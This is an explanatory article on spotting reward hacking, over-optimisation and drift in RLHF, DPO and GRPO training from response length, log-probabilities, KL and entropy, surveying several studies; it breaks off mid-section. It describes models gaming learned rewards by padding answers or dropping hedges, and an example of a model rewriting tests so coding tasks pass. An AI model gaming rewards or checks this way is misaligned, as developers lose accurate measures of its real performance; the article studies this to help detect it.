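# Response length and log-probability shifts as signs of reward hacking and drift in fine-tuned language models

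## Preference tuning, its failures and the first monitoring signals

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning are late stages in the training of a language model. Developers adjust a model that can already write so that its answers score better on some measure. The score may come from human judgements, another AI model or an automatic check. Because the measure only approximates what the developers want, training can raise the score while the answers get worse. Reading enough answers at every step to catch this is impractical, so developers also watch a few statistics that the training software can produce with little extra computation: the length of the answers, the probabilities the model gives to the words in them, and how far those probabilities have moved since training began.

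### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) begins its definitions with this factorisation.

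Suppose a user asks for a pet suggestion and the model answers "Get a cat". With a tiny vocabulary, and ignoring the marker that ends a response, the numbers might be these:

| Token drawn | Its probability | Log-probability | Alternatives at that position | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get | 0.50 | −0.69 | Try 0.25, Adopt 0.25 | 1.04 |
| a | 0.80 | −0.22 | one 0.20 | 0.50 |
| cat | 0.25 | −1.39 | dog 0.75 | 0.56 |

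The response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10. Its log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.10, or −2.30, which is also the sum of the three token log-probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Here that average is 2.30 / 3, or about 0.77, which gives a perplexity of about 2.15. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from a little over two equally likely options.

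Entropy measures the uncertainty of the whole next-token distribution. It is the negative sum of each possible token's probability times its log-probability, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A sampled token can have a low log-probability even when entropy is modest. In the last row of the table, "cat" was an unlikely draw, but entropy was modest because most of the probability was on "dog".

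Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cat" from 0.25 to 0.90 without changing the probabilities at other positions. The log-probability of the response rises to −1.02 and its perplexity falls to 1.41. The difference between the new and old log-probabilities, 1.28, is the log-ratio. The KL divergence between the two models is the average log-ratio over text sampled from the tuned model, which training software estimates from samples. At the third position, it is 0.95 nats. Entropy at that position first rises, reaching 0.69 when "cat" and "dog" are at 0.5 each, then falls to 0.33, below its starting value.

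Total log-probability is a sum over a response's tokens, while perplexity depends on the average per token. A 300-token answer with the same average as "Get a cat" has a total log-probability of about −230. If a training run makes answers longer without changing that average, total log-probability falls and perplexity stays the same.

### Three ways of moving the probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people will choose. The model in training, called the policy, then writes responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

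$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset, y a response, π the policy and r the reward model's score, which is the proxy reward that training maximises. The average E runs over the prompts and the responses that the policy generates for them. The reference model π<sub>0</sub> is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. The classic algorithm for this training is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Another network, the value model, predicts the expected reward at each token, and the advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less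 probable. It also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in a single round of updates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Small values of β therefore allow large distortions: at β = 0.1, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 22,000 in relative probability. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If the reward fixes the log-ratio, then the log-ratio, times β, can serve as the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses to it. That gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of preferred (y<sub>w</sub>)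 and rejected (y<sub>l</sub>) responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_i=\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}$$

The average is now over the pairs in the dataset, Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, a training run produces no rollouts whose length or entropy developers could plot, unless they sample some separately.

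Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Its best-known algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For a right-or-wrong reward, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage as the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, every token in the correct ones gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in the others about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect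 on the policy. DeepSeek's original GRPO includes a KL penalty in the loss, but Lambert notes that many RLVR pipelines now switch it off. In those runs, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, though developers can still measure how far it has moved.

### Hacking, over-optimisation, drift and collapse

The literature has many names for what goes wrong in such training and often uses them interchangeably. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms for reward hacking or closely related terms. This grouping is acceptable in a survey of causes but too coarse for reading training curves, because evidence that establishes one of these problems may have no bearing on another.

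Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the intended task better. Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point in training, further gains in proxy reward come with falling gold reward. Gold reward is the quality the developers actually want or, in an experiment, a stronger measurement that stands in for it. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation, which results from optimising too hard against an imperfect external signal, from ordinary overfitting, where a model learns data too narrow for its later use. Drift is any movement of the policy's output distribution away from the reference model, harmful or not. Collapse is a breakdown in which outputs become nearly identical, degenerate or useless.

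A model can hack its reward without being over-optimised. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 coding tasks before training, and afterwards solves 55 and passes another 10 by rewriting the tests. Its proxy reward has risen from 40 to 65 and its gold reward from 40 to 55, and its code may be as varied and fluent as before. Real figures are compatible with this example. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version tuned by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The review treats the comparison as suggestive evidence about one model family and warns against pooling different kinds of hack into one rate. The rate also depends on how hacking is defined. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reserves the term for behaviour that raises proxy reward and lowers true reward.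 Under that definition, tampering with the tests on a task the model would have failed anyway might not count.

Reward hacking can occur without drift. The starting model may already exploit a flaw in the reward, or developers may optimise the prompt instead of the weights. In both cases the weights are unchanged, so the KL divergence from the starting model under the same prompt is zero.

Over-optimisation without hacking is harder to isolate, since a gap between proxy and gold reward is itself a kind of flaw. Side effects are the clearest candidates. Lambert quotes a note from Alibaba's team on its early Qwen models, in which DPO improved human preference results but lowered benchmark scores. People did prefer the answers, so the gain was real on that measure. If the developers wanted both qualities, training had gone too far for their purposes, but the policy need not have exploited a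 loophole. The updates that improved the chat may have disturbed abilities that no one was rewarding.

Drift without any of the other three is just successful training, since training can't improve a model's answers without changing its probabilities. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

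A model can also collapse while its proxy reward falls, which rules out hacking as the explanation. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. The warning signs were a shorter average response, incomplete sentences in the displayed samples and a sudden drop in reward, and the value model's loss rose before or during the breakdown. In *Regularization*, Lambert lists other signs of collapse, including repeated text, switches of language and large numbers of special characters. Rerunning benchmarks that tuning rarely changes, such as the knowledge test MMLU, provides a check that does not depend on the style of the output. Lambert writes that these scores can fall by 10 to 20 points in a single training job when the set-up is badly broken.

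### The experiment in "Secrets of RLHF"

Researchers were already tracking KL divergence when Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, described monitoring it together with perplexity and response length. The group, from Fudan University and ByteDance, wanted to know why PPO training of language models failed so often and whether they could tell good runs from bad ones without human judges.

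The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model tuned on a million instruction examples. They trained the reward model on comparisons that professional annotators had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, then ran plain PPO on about 28,000 queries. The run looked healthy by the usual curves, as the training loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed. But when human judges and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model, the higher rewards did not mean better answers. The distribution of rewards matched the original one during the stable period, but later grew a long tail of responses with abnormally high scores. The researchers concluded that the best version of the model probably comes before the collapse, at a point that can't be identified from the reward curve.

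They compared good and bad runs and found that KL divergence, perplexity and average response length all changed markedly when reward and human judgement diverged. The collapsed model gave uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity because it had settled into a few patterns and produced them with high probability. They called this "pattern collapse".

Inspection of the reward model suggests that its bias toward longer responses caused the extra length. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores departed furthest from human preference, the response it scored higher was notably longer than the one people had chosen and tended to contain invented facts. In one pair, which answered a question about who Zou Kai was, the shorter response correctly introduced the Olympic gymnast in a sentence. The longer one got his birth date and birthplace wrong, but the reward model scored it significantly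 higher. A policy trained against this reward model could therefore raise its reward by writing longer responses. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because the paper does not test whether the growth stops when the length bias is removed from the reward model.

They used the three signals to compare variants of PPO. Rescaling the rewards made little difference. Normalising and clipping them kept training stable for a while, but the same trends returned, which suggests that collapse had only been delayed. Penalising KL divergence or low entropy gave lasting stability. They recommended the KL penalty because the entropy term was so sensitive that changing one threshold by 10% made their runs fail. Their final recipe, PPO-max, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness prompts in English, annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and those of the untuned starting model 5%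 of the time. On helpfulness the margin was narrower, at 44% to 30%.

In the same experiments, length and perplexity shifted in a similar way early in training under every method the group tried, including those that later succeeded. The group thought this might be a sign of bias in the reward model. An alarm set on those shifts would therefore have gone off in good runs too. The group also found that RLHF could improve responses significantly while the KL divergence from the starting model stayed close to zero, so a flat KL curve does not prove that behaviour has stayed the same.

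Zheng and colleagues found that the metrics could reveal instability and catch serious deviations promptly, but that it was still difficult to tell apart two models of similar ability, and that stability did not guarantee a better model. They listed the lack of a suitable performance indicator among the limits of their work. Another limit is that they chose the metrics by looking back over runs whose outcome they already knew, mostly at a single model size, and did not report how often the same metrics would mislead someone who did not know the outcome. "Pattern collapse" also covers several conditions. In the same run, the policy had exploited the reward model, trained past the useful point, moved away from its reference and narrowed its output, so the experiment does not show which of these lower perplexity or greater length was tracking.

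The practice has continued in other set-ups. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to RLVR on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a similar divergence with a different kind of reward, which rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length when entropy collapses and then explodes. If reward rises while evaluation results fall, the recommended checks are instead the separate components of the reward and an audit of the model's behaviour. This advice implies that easily computed statistics are better evidence of some failures than of others. A longer answer may be padding or a fuller explanation, and lower perplexity may come from a stock phrase or from a problem the model has learned to solve. In the 2023 experiment, these signals moved together in a run that had gone wrong, but the experiment did not establish what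 each one is evidence of.

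## Response length when the reward is a learned judgement

Zheng and colleagues suspected that their reward model's bias had made the answers longer, but did not test this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through each stage of RLHF. Annotators choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter. A reward model fitted to their choices learns to use length as a proxy for quality, because length is easier to detect. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more probable, since they score higher.

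### How a slight preference becomes a large one

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models in three settings. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open questions. Stack has pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, and upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD has synthetic dialogues, and a model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions.

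| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The preference for longer answers in the data is mild, and some of it is probably legitimate, since a longer answer to a technical question often contains more of what the reader needs. The reward models amplified this preference. On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

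To find out why, the researchers tracked the reward model's confidence in ranking each training pair across epochs. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little from them. The pairs it ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, while its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The reward model seems to have learned to favor longer answers from a minority of easy examples, then applied that rule everywhere.

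In PPO, the longer rollouts tend to get a positive advantage, so each update makes the model more likely to begin another sentence where a shorter answer would have stopped. Over thousands of rollouts, this shifts the whole distribution of lengths upward.

### Splitting the reward gain

To measure how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any increase within a group must come from something other than length. The rest of the increase comes from answers moving from short, low-scoring groups to long, high-scoring ones.

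A made-up example with two groups shows the arithmetic:

| | Share before | Mean reward before | Share after | Mean reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.25 |
| Long answers | 30% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.85 |
| All answers | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.67 |

The mean reward rises by 0.29. Forty percent of the answers have moved from the short group to the long one, where the reward was 0.60 higher before training. This shift in length accounts for 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 of the gain, or 83%. The other 0.05 is the improvement within the groups, which here is the same in both.

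In the real runs, the gain within length groups made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure may be unreliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few groups contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

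Even a split as lopsided as the one in the example does not prove reward hacking. If careful human readers would also give the long answers 0.80 and the short ones 0.20, the policy has learned to write fuller answers and the 0.24 is a real improvement. If they would give both kinds 0.20, because the long answers only restate the short ones, the 0.24 is an exploit. The split is the same in both cases because it uses only lengths and proxy rewards. The other 0.05 could also be an exploit, if it comes from a more confident tone that the reward model overrates. Each group also pools different prompts, so it may contain both a 200-token answer to a hard question from before training and one that pads out an easy question from after training. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring gold reward, preferably on answers to the same prompts.

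Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length and less the further an answer was from it. A panel of AI judges then compared each policy with its starting model. By this test, training on length alone worked about as well as training with the learned reward models. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policies trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

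A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain all the results. Sampling eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens but won 56%, so training for length had evidently changed the content as well. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target. Without the penalty, answers were longer but win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

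### Attempts to remove the bias from the reward

Singhal and colleagues tested whether the increase in length depends on PPO's hyperparameters and training setup by tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a penalty for length and excluding long rollouts from the updates. The modified versions always earned a lower reward than standard PPO, and their answers were usually shorter than standard PPO's but still longer than the starting model's. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty cut the average length from 230 to 120 tokens, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. The length penalty and the exclusion of long rollouts each failed in two of the three settings, where the reward did not rise during training.

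Changes to the preference data gave mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. RLHF therefore doesn't always make answers longer, but none of the interventions worked in every setting.

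*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model so that it produces two scores from the same internal features. The model is trained so that the sum of the scores predicts human choices. An added term in the loss pushes one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. Because the AI judges in the evaluation also had a length bias, the researchers compared methods by the best win score each achieved at a given answer length. ODIN did better than ordinary reward models, including those combined with a length penalty. A stronger KL penalty limited length but also lowered the win score.

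Removing all correlation between reward and length assumes that length is unrelated to quality. Where good answers tend to be longer, a reward uncorrelated with length will undervalue them. Something similar seems to have happened with newer reward models, whose developers curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

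All five models failed this test to a statistically significant degree. The oldest one performed at chance when the answers were similar in length and did much better when the correct answer was the long one. Several newer ones were instead less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. A policy trained against one of these newer reward models could raise its score by leaving out useful steps, and a developer who watches only for growing length would miss it.

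### Length exploitation in DPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, but the resulting model can write much longer ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. Without a length correction, the trained models wrote answers that were on average about twice as long as those in the data and well outside their usual range. Smaller values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

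The researchers looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of a response. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote itself. Some of that may be because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and the log-ratios of text sampled from the policy are positive on average. A check on the preference data alone would have missed the problem.

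In one run on the dialogues, the answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly learned to write longer answers, which the judge also favours, and then failed to learn subtler features.

Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

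$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α sets the strength of the correction. A pair has less effect on the policy when the preferred answer is the longer one, because the length term already accounts for part of the preference, and more effect when the preferred answer is shorter. The corrected dialogue model improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than the standard one, with answers about half as long. This result is more convincing because the judge is known to prefer long answers. At equal average length, the corrected models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. The experiments cover only one model size.

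*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, regardless of any bias in the data. The variant it proposes shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance.

### Whether better answers needed the extra length

Experiments on current models show the same growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on chat prompts, with thinking mode switched off. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The answers doubled in length despite the reward model's curated training data. Li, Lou and colleagues also tested a modified method, group relative reward rescaling. The scores below come from two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers to user prompts.

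| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

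The usual way to discourage length is to subtract a penalty from the reward. A policy can then gain by writing very short answers, however bad they are. In Li and colleagues' tests, every strength of subtracted penalty they tried led to a rapid drop in length and much worse performance. Their method multiplies the reward instead:

$$\hat r = r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

In this formula, ℓ is the length of an answer and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group of rollouts for the same prompt. With the chosen α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. Shortening an answer therefore gains little unless the answer is good: halving an average-length answer gains about 0.10 if its reward is 0.9, but only about 0.01 if its reward is 0.1. Comparing lengths within a group also keeps the penalty from being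 larger for prompts that call for long answers.

With the rescaled reward, Qwen3-8B improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers grew by seven tokens. A gain of that size therefore did not require the 1,172 tokens that ordinary GRPO added. Some of those tokens may still have contributed to ordinary GRPO's own gain of more than 13 points, in answers that the rescaled method learned to improve in another way. With the rescaled method, length rose early in training and fell later, so some growth may have been useful while the policy was still learning. The smaller model kept about 240 additional tokens on the same benchmark even with the rescaled reward.

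The results also show that growth in length is a poor guide to quality. Ordinary GRPO made both models' answers more than twice as long on AlpacaEval, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 3.3 points while the 4-billion-parameter model's fell by 6.2. Length also grows when the reward is an automatic check of the answer, but through a different mechanism.

### Length-controlled win rates

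AI judges can share the reward model's bias, so a rising win rate does not show whether longer answers are better. AlpacaEval, for example, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers originally did not control for length because human annotators had shown similar biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

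Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(a+b\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+c\,d_x\right)$$

The term a is the general difference between the two models. ℓ<sub>m</sub> and ℓ<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the evaluated model's answer and the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and b is the fitted effect of length. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, d<sub>x</sub>. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. If a model differs from the baseline only by a length term of 0.6, its raw win rate is about 65% and its controlled win rate is 50%.

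With this correction, the baseline's range under the two instructions narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation of AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The controlled score therefore matches human preference across models more closely. This does not show that it accurately compares one model at two points in a training run, which is how developers would use it to look for over-optimisation.

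Length still has some influence on the controlled score. An older GPT-4 model scored 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked to be verbose. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved a single model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Someone who knows the formula can also exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Constraining the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%.

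The score estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. If a model's answers are better because they include a necessary warning or a worked step, the length adjustment can also leave part of that improvement out of the score. If a policy almost always writes more than the baseline, there are few answers of equal length to check the estimate against, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

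### When suppressing length strengthens another bias

A developer might respond by penalising length until the curve is flat. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when length is controlled. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, again with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

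| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The separation score is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, so 0.5 would be chance. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU did not change, and neither did a measure of how readily the model gives in to a user. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the deterioration.

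Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when a correction removes one way of exploiting the reward, optimisation shifts to another that is correlated with it. The explanation is plausible here because expressions of doubt take up tokens. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Cutting the hedge therefore reduces the length penalty and also raises the reward model's score. But the experiment does not show that overconfidence accounts for the 15-point loss on TriviaQA, because the penalty might also have removed text that helped the model reach the right answer. The penalty was also subtracted from the reward, a method that performed badly in Li and colleagues' tests, so a multiplied penalty might do less damage. However, Li and colleagues' main chat results are benchmark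 scores and token counts, which would not reveal a change in confidence.

The correlation between reward and length can also be misleading when it is measured across prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than the original one. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training.

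They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has created a new bias or removed something useful, even when the true quality of every test answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the reference model. Features such as length and confidence correlate differently in different models' writing, so the same corrected reward can improve one policy and harm another.

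Developers can tell whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another by sampling answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, then measuring both the quality of the answers and other features that might have shifted. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the policy's own answers but reports only a win rate. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. Of the 30 published works on correcting reward biases that they surveyed, none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

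## Response length when the reward checks the answer

The automatic check in RLVR does not reward length, so it lacks learned reward models' bias toward long answers. Response length still changes a lot, increasing in some runs and decreasing in others.

Some of the growth is useful, because a model needs tokens to test its result or try a second approach. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its responses began at about 500 tokens and grew steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 2% to 37%. Words such as "verify" and "wait" became more common.

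DeepSeek had seen the same growth in R1-Zero, and many researchers came to treat rising response length as a sign that a model was learning to reason. But length also rises when a model pads its answers, or when the training formula penalises long failures too little. Falling length is also ambiguous, since the model may have dropped needless steps or stopped reasoning altogether.

### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

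Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to a division in GRPO's formula. Leaving out the clipping, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts for a prompt, |y<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and A<sub>i</sub> is its advantage. The ratio ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, and dividing by |y<sub>i</sub>| gives each token less weight when the rollout is longer.

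In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Suppose one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. The last column shows the weights if the formula divided both advantages by the same constant, here 1,000.

| Wrong answer | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |
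| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.00058 |

In GRPO, each token of the short answer gets ten times the penalty of each token of the long one. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so GRPO multiplies the whole response's gradient by A/|y|, the advantage divided by the response's length in tokens. Ordinary policy-gradient training would make the same update if the short answer had an advantage of −0.0058 and the long one −0.00058. Among wrong answers, probability therefore shifts toward the long ones, even if they are no closer to being right.

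Among correct answers, dividing by length instead favours shorter ones. With an advantage of 1.73, a 100-token answer gets 0.0173 per token and a 1,000-token answer gets 0.00173. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if correct and wrong answers are about equally long, the two effects have equal total weight. Dividing by length is therefore more likely to widen the length gap between wrong and correct answers than to raise the mean length.

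Other experiments had similar results. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares fine-tuning on correct and incorrect responses with fine-tuning on correct ones alone. Including the incorrect responses made outputs longer, mainly because wrong answers got longer. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens early in GRPO training and 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. That comparison covers only 100 problems, so the 5% increase is weak evidence by itself.

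Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, replaces |y<sub>i</sub>| with a constant such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method. Length rose along with reward in both runs, so dividing by response length cannot explain all the growth. After the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer only in the GRPO run. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

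Switching to PPO may not avoid the problem. PPO's published formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. A developer has to read the loss function's code to know whether a run has this bias.

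### The runaway length of ZAYA1-8B

The KL term, which is meant to limit drift, can also reward length. The AI company Zyphra saw this while developing its reasoning model ZAYA1-8B. In early stress tests with a large KL coefficient, rollouts kept getting longer while the reward did not improve (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*).

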